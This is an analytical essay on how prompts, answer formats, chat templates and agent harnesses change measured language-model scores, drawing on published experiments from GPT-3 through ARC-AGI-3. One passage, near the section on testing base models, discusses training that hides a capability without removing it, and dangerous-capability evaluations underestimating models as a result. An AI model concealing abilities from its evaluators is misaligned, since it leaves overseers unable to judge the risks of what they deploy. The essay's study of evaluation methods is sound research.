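On OpenBookQA, choosing the option with the highest probability after the neutral phrase alone was right 10.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The right answers therefore tended to be rarer phrases, which the plain rule penalized.

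To check their explanation, they used a test that asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event. They scored how well each option predicted the event, rather than how well the event predicted each option. The scored text was then the same for both options, so different wordings couldn't compete, and every method did well.

No rule gave the highest score on every test, and the correction lowered the HellaSwag score. A tester who reports the best of the three needs the right answers to pick it. Brown and colleagues had already used a similar correction for GPT-3, but on only three of more than 20 tests.

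### Colons, spaces and commas

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied a prompt's formatting (separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering style of lists) but kept the words and examples the same. For each of 53 classification tasks, they sampled ten formats that an ordinary user might choose and measured the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

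The median spread across formats was 7.5 points. In one case, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B varied by 76 points. In another, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B from 4.3% to 82.6%. The task was to sort passages into four types, so a model that lacked the ability should have scored about 25% by guessing. The 4.3% score suggests that the format pushed the model toward wrong labels.

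These effects were hard to predict. If one change to the format helped, a second was no more likely than chance to help further, so a tester can't reliably improve a format one small step at a time.

Formatting could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points with a different format. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so an ordinary significance test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

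Larger layout changes can have equally unpredictable effects. Zhang, Dugan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*, rewrote 12 tasks as Python code. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, this raised accuracy from 62.2% to 72.7% on a task that involved putting two steps of a how-to article in order. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.8% on a related task that asked about the goal of a step from the same website. On average, ordinary text did better than code.

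Gwern reported that adding commas to numbers improved GPT-3's arithmetic enormously, and attributed the gain to tokenization. Without commas, GPT-3 reads a long number as tokens that may contain different numbers of digits, which makes it harder to line up the units, tens and hundreds. The explanation is plausible because commas separate the digits into regular groups of three, but the report comes from informal experiments.

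### The Word-in-Context test

Brown and colleagues got 49.4% from GPT-3 on Word-in-Context, a test of word meaning, while Gwern reported more than 70%. The difference looks at first like another formatting problem.

But the successful prompts did more than change the layout. *Re-Running Word in Context*, Ecosyste.ms' listing of code for a later rerun, traces the discovery to a 2020 wiki post by a developer who had added a "thinkthru step". The prompt in Matt Brockman's notebook on nbviewer presents a sentence as something Tom said, then has Tom explain a word in it by giving another word, which the model has to fill in. *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* also cites Brockman's work as an example of getting the model to show its reasoning. The gain is therefore better attributed to written reasoning steps than to punctuation.

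HyperWrite, a company that makes AI writing tools, reran the test and found that every version of the largest GPT-3, including the original, could score at least 60% on the development set. This is good evidence that the 49.4% score underestimated the model, but it doesn't confirm that the original version could score above 70%.

### A good prompt for one model may be bad for another

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran a collection of few-shot prompts for film reviews on several models. How well a prompt worked on one model was almost uncorrelated with how well it worked on another. This is evidence against some prompts being simply clearer, since clearer prompts should help most models. Average accuracy ranged from 51.9% for the smallest GPT-3 model, Ada, to 69.4% for the next one up, Babbage. Because Ada was barely above chance, the differences between prompts on it were mostly luck.

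Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between how well different example orders worked on the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights. But the larger model did almost equally well with every order on film reviews, so its ranking may have been mostly noise. One order scored 88.7% on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on the one with 0.8 billion, which is clearer evidence that a good order for one model can be a poor one for another. Sclar and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between models in how well formats worked.

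These results make it risky to reuse one prompt for every model. A prompt that a developer has tuned on its own model may understate the capabilities of a competitor's model, or of the developer's next one, even though every model gets the same text.

### Formats that cost weak models more

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow an idea from child psychology. A young child may understand a story but fail a test about it because the question is confusing. Auxiliary task demands are difficulties like this, which come from the test format rather than the ability it is supposed to measure.

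One study compared more and less demanding formats on 13 base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. To test grammar, for example, the demanding format showed the model two sentences and asked it to answer "1" or "2" for the more grammatical one. The easier format checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The study made a similar comparison for word prediction, and for two kinds of reasoning puzzle it compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list.

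The demanding format usually gave lower scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant in three of the four areas, though only just for grammar. The gap stayed fairly flat in the Pythia family of models. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, its abilities also showed up earlier with the easier methods.

A demanding answer format can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a small model scores 70% with an easier format and 52% with the demanding one, while a large model scores 80% and 78%. The large model is 10 points better at the task but looks 26 points better with the demanding format. Someone who saw only the 52% and 78% might conclude that the ability had suddenly appeared in the large model.

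The demanding format can be the right choice if users will have to ask the model questions in words, because its ability to interpret them then matters too. But the score then measures two abilities, and you can't tell from a low score which one the model lacks.

### Has sensitivity shrunk?

The spread in scores across formats seems to shrink as models become more capable, although the evidence is patchy. Sclar and colleagues tried 320 formats per task on two larger models. The median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned chat model, even though they scored GPT-3.5 by a method that tends to give larger spreads. GPT-3.5 still varied by 56 points on one task. They also found large spreads in Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, so instruction tuning didn't remove the problem by itself.

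None of these experiments included the chat models of 2026, so they don't establish how much formatting matters for the strongest current systems. For agents, the harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and prompts) now determines many of these formatting choices.

Base models were still very sensitive to prompt format in 2025. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four formats on two Qwen base models. Two were chat templates, which are fixed pieces of text that mark where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. One template came from Qwen and the other from DeepSeek's R1 project, which describes an assistant that reasons before answering. The third format added four worked examples, and the fourth was the question alone. Scores were averaged over five maths tests.

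| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model's score of zero can't reflect its ability at maths, because the model solved 69% of the problems on one test when given the question alone. A tester using only the R1 template would also have ranked the smaller model higher.

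The Qwen models did best without a template, which is surprising because GPT-3 often responded to a bare question by writing more questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included plain questions followed directly by answers in the pretraining text. If so, an answer is the most likely continuation of a bare question, and the R1 template makes the prompt less like that text. The Llama and DeepSeek base models they tested behaved more like GPT-3 and answered more often with the R1 template.

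The choice of template can also exaggerate the gains from later training. With suitable training problems, reinforcement learning brought the smaller Qwen model to about 40% whichever prompt it started with. That is a gain of about 32 points over its starting score with the R1 template, but only about 7 over its starting score with the question alone.

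## When does a better score show that the ability was already there?

A higher score after a change of prompt is good evidence of an existing ability if the prompt also works on new questions and couldn't have supplied the answers itself. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because it covers only the prompts somebody tried. Gwern's claim that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" is right about absence but too strong about presence, since the prompt may have supplied the answers or may fail on new questions.

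### Presence and absence

Roughly, a model can do a task if some prompt gets it to do the task. One working prompt can establish that it can, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

There is probably no fast method that always works for deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length will get a given model to produce the required answers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is NP-complete, even for a single question. A fast method for it would therefore also solve a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists. But the proof uses a specially constructed model, so finding prompts for real models may be much easier.

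A correct answer doesn't always show that the model has the ability being tested. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the model can add. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who give this example, also imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, but we wouldn't credit it with any interesting ability.

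### Four ways a prompt can raise a score

| What the prompt does | Example | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the task | Labelling the lines "French:" and "English:" | The model could already translate |
| Changes the inferred author | Putting correct code, not buggy code, before a problem | The model could already write better code |
| Allows more computation | "Let's think step by step" | The model can do the task if it has room to write out the steps |
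| Supplies part of the answer | "Whatever I ask, output 57" | Nothing about the part supplied |

A better score is evidence of some ability unless the prompt supplies the answer, but which ability depends on what the prompt contains. If the prompt contains solved examples of an invented rule, success shows that the model can work out the rule and apply it, not that it knew the rule beforehand. If the prompt includes a relevant fact, success shows at most that the model can use that fact.

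A useful check is to keep the prompt and change the question. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while one following the instruction will still answer 57. Changing "plus" to "and" shouldn't affect the answer of a model that is adding. The Chess-GPT experiment passes a similar check, because the same push helped in thousands of different positions.

### Prompts chosen on the test questions

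A tester who tries many prompts and reports the best one may let the answers influence the prompt, even if the prompt doesn't contain them. Perez, Kiela and Cho measured how much this matters in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). They tested nine models, from one with 82 million weights up to GPT-3, on recalling facts such as where Dante was born. They had about 12 prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact.

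"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" compared the prompt that scored highest on the test questions with prompts selected using only five solved examples. One selection method was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. The selected prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and recovered only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help for the smaller models tested.

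Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated few-shot ability. That seems right about what a user with five examples can expect. It is less clearly right about latent capability, because a prompt that works on new questions is evidence of the ability no matter how somebody found it.

When a tester tries many prompts, the best score is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tries each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. On new questions, that prompt will average 50%. Some of the 5 to 7 points that Perez and colleagues found may be luck, since they picked the best prompts by their test accuracy.

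The control is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it once on another. If the tester has only one set, it helps to know how many prompts they tried. For M prompts written in advance and N independent questions, the chance that any prompt scores more than ε above its true accuracy is at most

M × exp(−2Nε²).

If we allow at most a 5% chance that any prompt's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than the margin, the margin is 17 points for 20 prompts and 100 questions, and 7 points for 1,000 prompts and 1,000 questions. Perez and colleagues accordingly recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and how they chose among them.

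Automated searches can try far more prompts than a person can. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 156 bits, in principle enough to encode the answers to 156 yes-or-no questions. Yu and colleagues prove that, roughly, a prompt's performance carries over to new questions only if the search used more questions than the prompt has tokens.

### Prompts that force an answer

For a single question, a search can often find a prompt that makes a model give whatever answer the searcher chose. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prefixes of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. They used three models with 7 billion to 40 billion weights.

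Adding tokens to the prompt made the target the model's most likely next token at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely tokens. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, this worked 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Some tokens went from least likely to most likely with four added tokens or fewer.

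So short prompts can force many outputs, but not all. The 46% is a minimum, because the search may have missed prompts that work. But the experiment covered only single tokens, and forcing one word is much easier than forcing a working program.

A simple control is to run the same search for a wrong answer. If the search can make the model answer "Lyon" as easily as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, getting "Paris" is no evidence that the model knows the capital. A stronger test is to require one prompt to work on many questions.

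A placebo prompt, which contains no information about the task, gives a baseline for the real prompt. The blogger nostalgebraist describes such a comparison by another blogger, janus, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). In larger models, more of the few-shot performance came from the improvement between the placebo and a zero-shot prompt, and less came from adding examples. This supports the view that larger models needed the examples less to identify the task.

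The tester can also try the method on a model that shouldn't have the ability. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a version of GPT-2 with random weights, using a learned prompt made of adjustable numbers instead of words. The model scored much better than chance, but barely better than always giving the most common label. Random weights contain no learned information, so the prompt itself had apparently encoded which label was most common. A tester who compared the score only with chance would have mistaken this for an ability of the model.

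### Lucky hits

A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of getting a question right at least once in ten tries. Lucky correct answers are less likely when questions are open-ended, but they are still possible. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) points out that a well-trained model has a nonzero probability of producing any meaningful sentence. It therefore reserves the term "controllable" for models that a user can steer to a chosen meaning almost every time.

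The more samples a model gets, the weaker the evidence from a single success. Suppose that a model with the ability answers correctly 20% of the time and one without it 0.1% of the time. The model with the ability is then about 135 times as likely to succeed at least once in five samples, but only 1.6 times as likely in 1,000, because by then even the model without it will probably have guessed correctly once. So a high pass@k needs to be compared with guessing, or with a weaker model given the same number of samples. Reporting how often the model succeeded is more informative than reporting whether it ever did.

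### A failure that more examples didn't fix

GPT-3's failure on parity looks different from the failures that better prompts fixed. The task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Gwern prompted GPT-3 with solved examples, putting spaces between the digits to avoid tokenization problems. GPT-3 usually just copied the previous line, according to an answer in the forum thread *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*. It gave 0 and 1 probabilities of about 50% each, and Gwern found that adding more examples didn't change this.

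The output alone would have been weak evidence, because copying a line isn't an attempt at the task, but the probabilities are better evidence. When a biased prompt made GPT-3 call most film reviews positive, it still gave "positive" a higher probability for reviews that really were positive. On parity, it showed no such tendency toward the right answer.

However, parity hides partial ability unusually well, because missing one digit reverses the answer. If a model keeps track of the count with a 10% chance of a slip at each digit, its accuracy on strings of n digits is

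(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2.

The figure is 76% for three digits but only 53% for twelve, so short strings make a fairer test. The answer in the thread also suggests writing out the steps, which would turn the task into a series of easy updates to a running count. Gwern's result is good evidence that GPT-3 couldn't work out parity immediately, but it doesn't show what GPT-3 could do with written steps.

### What zero successes show

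As in the pass@k formula, a model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no successes can use this to find the success rates that would make that result less than 5% likely.

| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this result if the true success rate is 1% | Highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
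| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

A model with a 1% success rate can therefore easily fail a hundred times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The third column can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. These figures assume sampling rather than greedy decoding.

More importantly, these limits apply only to the prompt tested. Suppose one prompt in 50 works nearly every time and the others never do. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 98% chance of missing the ability. If the tester instead runs 100 random prompts ten times each, the chance falls to 13%. This figure assumes that the tester's prompts are a fair sample. If the tester can't think of any prompt that works, more attempts won't help.

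### What a prompt cannot add

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give theoretical reasons why no prompt can make a model do certain tasks. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, they treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence it updates on. They conclude that prompting has fundamental limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

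A coin illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a model has learned to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After a prompt with h heads and t tails, its belief about p is proportional to

pʰ × (1 − p)ᵗ.

If the prompt mixes heads and tails, this curve has one peak. A long prompt with one head in every five flips puts that peak at about a 20% chance of heads. No prompt can produce the two peaks needed to represent a coin whose chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, and nothing in between, but further training on such coins could.

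Limits on prompting have also been proved for transformers, the type of network that most language models use. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a given single transformer layer, there are datasets that no prompt, however long, can make it memorise. Yu and colleagues find that even with a full model, no prompt of reasonable length can produce some combinations of answers. They also find that when a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to all questions that share the same length and last token.

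"Some prompt works" is too weak a definition of ability. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, so this definition would credit that transformer with every skill a program can have. But the transformer has special weights, and the prompt in effect supplies the program. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier proofs that prompting can approximate any function in a broad class also rely on particular weights, which training may never find. These proofs therefore don't show that GPT-3 could do every task if it got the right prompt.

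### What it means to have an ability

Harding and Sharadin start from a definition they think most researchers already use. A model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling settings. This definition correctly allows a model to have an ability and still fail under a bad prompt. But it also counts success that comes from a prompt that gives the answer, such as "output 57", or from memorising the test. They mention evidence that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

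Their own definition adds a requirement. A model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. "Attempt" doesn't imply that the model has intentions. They suggest checking whether an output is an attempt by changing the question, as in the addition example. The output should change when a relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does.

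A tester would try many questions under several prompts, use a check chosen in advance to discard outputs that don't attempt the task, and measure the success rate among the rest. This is close to Reynolds and McDonell's advice about unattempted cases. It also separates two effects of prompting. According to Harding and Sharadin, examples mostly make a model more likely to attempt the task, while a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

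Like Reynolds and McDonell's check, the definition can still miss an ability when a model imitates a careless author. It also has no fixed standard for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin accept that the standard depends on the ability, and that even one success may be a concern if the ability is harmful.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more strictly, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. Under this definition, a single success or failure proves little. A failure, for example, may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer.

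nost goes further in this direction. After reading tens of thousands of samples from GPT models, nost saw no stable set of skills behind them, only a model getting each fact "right, then wrong, then right". On this view, an ability that depends on exact wording isn't a general ability. nost agrees that prompting vastly underestimates what models can do in principle, but argues that a carefully tuned prompt tests a combination of human and machine. The person contributes knowledge of the language and the task, and we can't tell how much of the result the model could have achieved alone.

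The post also warns that larger models are usually better at guessing the task from the prompt, so a rising score can exaggerate progress, much as a demanding answer format can. nost later stopped fully endorsing the post. Its prediction that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way GPT-2 wasn't was wrong, but its points about measurement don't depend on that prediction.

One reply is that people's performance depends on conditions too. Harding and Sharadin give the example of an expert who can spot forged Ming vases but fails in poor light, and who hasn't lost the skill. The comparison is convincing for a model that fails under a few odd prompts, but less so for one that succeeds under only a few odd prompts. If an expert could recognise forgeries in only one particular room, we would suspect that something in the room was helping.

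The better reply is to check how many variations of a task one prompt works on. nost concedes that if a single prompt works on all of them, the model must in some sense know how to do the task. The human contribution is then a fixed piece of text, which anyone can copy. If each question needs its own wording, and finding that wording requires knowing the answer, the ability belongs mostly to the person.

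If a model succeeds on a dangerous-capability evaluation only when the prompt is worded in a particular way, that is not very reassuring, because someone who finds a prompt that works on new problems can save it and share it.

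## Did instruction tuning make these methods unnecessary?

Instruction tuning made these methods mostly unnecessary for ordinary requests. A capable assistant's answer is now the likely continuation of almost any request, so users no longer have to build a context that makes it likely. But the choice of context still matters. Solved examples usually helped base models but lowered the scores of some reasoning models. Much of the text a model reads also now comes from its harness, the software around it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 100% with another.

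### The assistant as the default context

Developers usually begin instruction tuning by training a base model on requests paired with good answers, formatted with a chat template. They then train it toward answers that people or other models rate highly. In the mixture account, this changes the distributional prior. GPT-3 treated a lone request as a line from a web page, perhaps a list of exercises. A tuned model's default context is an assistant replying to a user, and the template acts as a built-in header for that context.

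Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in contexts where somebody competent answers the question, and 5% of the time in all others, such as lists of exam questions. With made-up weights, the formula gives:

| Model and prompt | Weight on a competent answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare question | 5% | 9% |
| Base model, solved examples | 95% | 76% |
| Tuned model, bare question | 99% | 79% |

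Tuning adds 70 points over the base model with the bare question, but only 3 points over the base model with a good prompt. In this example, tuning only selects an ability the model already had. If it also raised accuracy within the competent context from 80% to 90%, the tuned model would score 89%, which the base model couldn't reach through context inference alone. The useful comparison is therefore between the tuned model and the base model with its best prompt.

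### How much of the gain is selection

In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested how little tuning a base model needs by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. People judged the resulting model, *LIMA*, to be as good as or better than GPT-4 on 43% of 300 new requests. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model how to converse, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues proposed that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches them which format to use when responding to users.

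URIAL, which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues published later that year, does not change the model's weights. Its prompt describes a helpful assistant, gives three fixed examples of requests with well-organized answers, and ends with the user's request. This applies the few-shot method from 2020 to the task of being a good assistant. When OpenAI models judged the answers, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B did about as well with this prompt as their tuned versions.

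Lin and colleagues also checked which token the base model would have picked at each position in answers by the tuned Llama-2-7B-chat. The two models' choices matched about 78% of the time, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three about 92% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in stylistic words, such as transitions and disclaimers.

Those percentages make the models look more alike than they are. At each position, the base model was given the tuned model's answer up to that point, which showed what kind of text to continue. Also, 8% of a 200-token answer is 16 tokens, and one of them could determine whether the model answers at all or which method it uses.

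LIMA and URIAL also relied heavily on ratings of whole answers, which reward style. In 2024, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that URIAL did worse than instruction tuning on an established conversation test, especially with stronger base models. Using better examples in the prompt narrowed the gap.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, also from 2024, scored models on tasks such as maths and programming instead. A handful of training examples was enough to teach the style of the answers, but accuracy kept rising with more examples, roughly as a power law. This is good evidence against the claim that 1,000 examples bring out everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence that tuning created new abilities, because training can also raise accuracy by increasing how often a model reaches solutions it already finds occasionally, as the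 pass@k experiments showed.

### GPT-4 before and after tuning

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the effect on agent tasks in March 2024. It wanted to know how much safety margin testers should leave for improvements that a developer, or someone who stole the weights, might make after a test.

METR used 195 tasks in 12 groups, none of which it had used while developing its agents. The tasks included repairing broken servers, building small web services and answering hard science questions with web access. Its basic agent was a loop in which the model wrote an action as text, a program ran it as a Bash or Python command, and the model read the output and chose its next action. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

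METR ran this agent with the GPT-4 base model, whose prompt included a few-shot demonstration of an agent at work, and then with OpenAI's March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. It later improved the harness around the June version by switching to OpenAI's chat format and then adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

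| Model and agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic agent with a demonstration | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), basic agent | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), all tools and the second model | 38 ± 6% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks. OpenAI's training added about 26 points before rounding, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most advanced agent. METR's work on the harness added 8 points, a gain that wasn't statistically significant.

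METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thinks a better score was likely possible. The 26 points therefore estimate what tuning added over a hastily prompted base model, not over one with the best possible prompt. METR had also left out some groups of tasks on which an agent using GPT-4 Turbo, a later tuned model, never succeeded. This may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

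The base model's 5% score may include very little real success. GPQA, a science test that normally offers four options per question, made up 20% of the total weight. If METR kept those options, an agent that guessed at random on GPQA and failed everything else would also have scored about 5%. With a score this low, it is unclear how often the model attempted the task at all, which is the question Reynolds and McDonell asked about translation.

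Agent tasks are also harder to set up with a prompt than single questions, because the model has to stay in the right context for many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and any badly formed action makes it fail, a model that gets the format right in 90% of steps completes 12% of its runs, while one that gets it right in 99% completes 82%. Mistakes may also make a base model more likely to make further mistakes, since a transcript full of failed commands looks like the work of a poor agent. Codex, for example, wrote worse code after buggy examples.

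### The case for testing base models anyway

*Run evals on base models too*, a forum discussion, opens with the concern that Google DeepMind tested only its tuned models for dangerous capabilities. Training on human ratings can stop a model from displaying an ability without removing it. The opening post gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for playing close games but punished for winning. Its measured strength would fall, although it would need to keep much of its chess knowledge to make its losses close. Testing the base model would reveal the gap between the program's measured strength and what it could do.

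One commenter replied that companies usually have the opposite incentive. They want their models to be good at programming and at acting as agents, so they train these abilities in. The commenter accepted that tuned models might refuse harmful tasks or do poorly on them, but expected a small amount of fine-tuning to fix this. They recommended testing a "helpful-only" model, which a developer has trained to perform as well as possible with no safety restrictions. The original poster agreed that such a model would score higher than the base model, but worried about even training one.

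The METR result supports the reply for agent tasks, since a tester who relied on the GPT-4 base model would have badly underestimated GPT-4. Testing the base model also can't address the other half of the chess example, in which training makes the hidden ability stronger. The program might have become better than any human while it was being trained to lose gracefully, and the base model would not have had that training.

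The case for using base models is stronger on tasks that look like ordinary text. Another commenter in the discussion expects abilities to show most clearly in the format the model was trained on, and gives the example of chess, which appears in the training data mostly as game records. OpenAI's chat models play chess poorly, which is consistent with this. For short questions or text completion, running the base model as well takes little extra effort and could reveal something that tuning hides. On tasks that take many steps, the base model is a poor substitute for a well-tuned one.

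### Examples that lower the score

Microsoft's Medprompt method got GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, without fine-tuning. It gave GPT-4 solved examples similar to each question, with reasoning GPT-4 had written, and combined several answers. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested the same techniques on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. With no special prompting, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding solved examples made o1-preview's performance worse, but combining several answers still helped.

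DeepSeek reported the same problem in its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. Few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance, so DeepSeek advised users to describe the task directly and specify the output format. Before scoring R1, DeepSeek rewrote the few-shot prompts of some standard tests as zero-shot prompts. A tester who kept the old prompts for consistency would probably have scored R1 too low.

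These results make sense if examples mainly identify the task. A reasoning model can usually identify the task from the question, so examples add little and can hurt performance. Short worked solutions may lead the model to write a short solution, whereas R1's training rewarded long chains of thought. But neither paper isolates the cause, and both cover only particular models and tests. Examples are still necessary when the task follows an invented rule that appears only in them.

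### Is a base model still a base model?

Developers now often include instruction data in pretraining. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2024) says that the model's pretraining included instruction data for many tasks, to help it follow instructions and learn from prompts. In the same year, the developers of MiniCPM, another Chinese model family, mixed such data into the last part of pretraining. Similar data may be why later Qwen base models did best at maths when given a bare question.

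Ordinary web pages have had a similar effect since ChatGPT came out, because they now contain many of its answers. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and only 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% of harmful requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already there. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, didn't fit this pattern. A base model that refuses a request is already treating the text, to some degree, as a conversation with an AI assistant.

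This affects how far the earlier results carry over. LIMA started from a larger LLaMA 1 model, so copied ChatGPT answers in the pretraining data can't explain its success with 1,000 examples. METR's 5% may be too pessimistic about newer base models, because most of GPT-4's pretraining text dates from before September 2021 and newer models have seen far more text about assistants and agents. Most leading developers don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell how much instruction data it contains.

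### The harness as the new prompt

RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how researchers moved from testing base models with few-shot prompts to testing models on long tasks inside products and harnesses. In such a task, the user may write one sentence, while the harness determines most of what the model reads, including tool descriptions and the record of the model's earlier steps.

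ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how much those choices can matter. An agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a model that keeps forgetting what it has learned loses points even if it eventually solves a game.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material (compaction) instead of deleting it. The score on the public games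 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its products work the same way. The official harness left that reasoning out, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to continue an unfamiliar kind of text. The R1 template similarly took a Qwen base model's maths score to zero. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation passed a good test when ARC Prize ran the next model with and without its earlier reasoning.

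ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
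| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, performance appears to depend heavily on how much the model reasons, but the reasoning setting hardly matters with the adapter. The adapter also added 61.5 points when reasoning was set to "none", where there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of its benefit may come from how it handles the rest of the conversation.

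The gap persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 ahead of Fable 5.2, 100% to 97.7%, without stating which harness each score came from.

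Mixing harnesses can also distort measurements of progress over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. That score depended on the adapter, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness. On the official harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a huge gain, but of 55 points rather than 92.

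### Ability revealed or help supplied?

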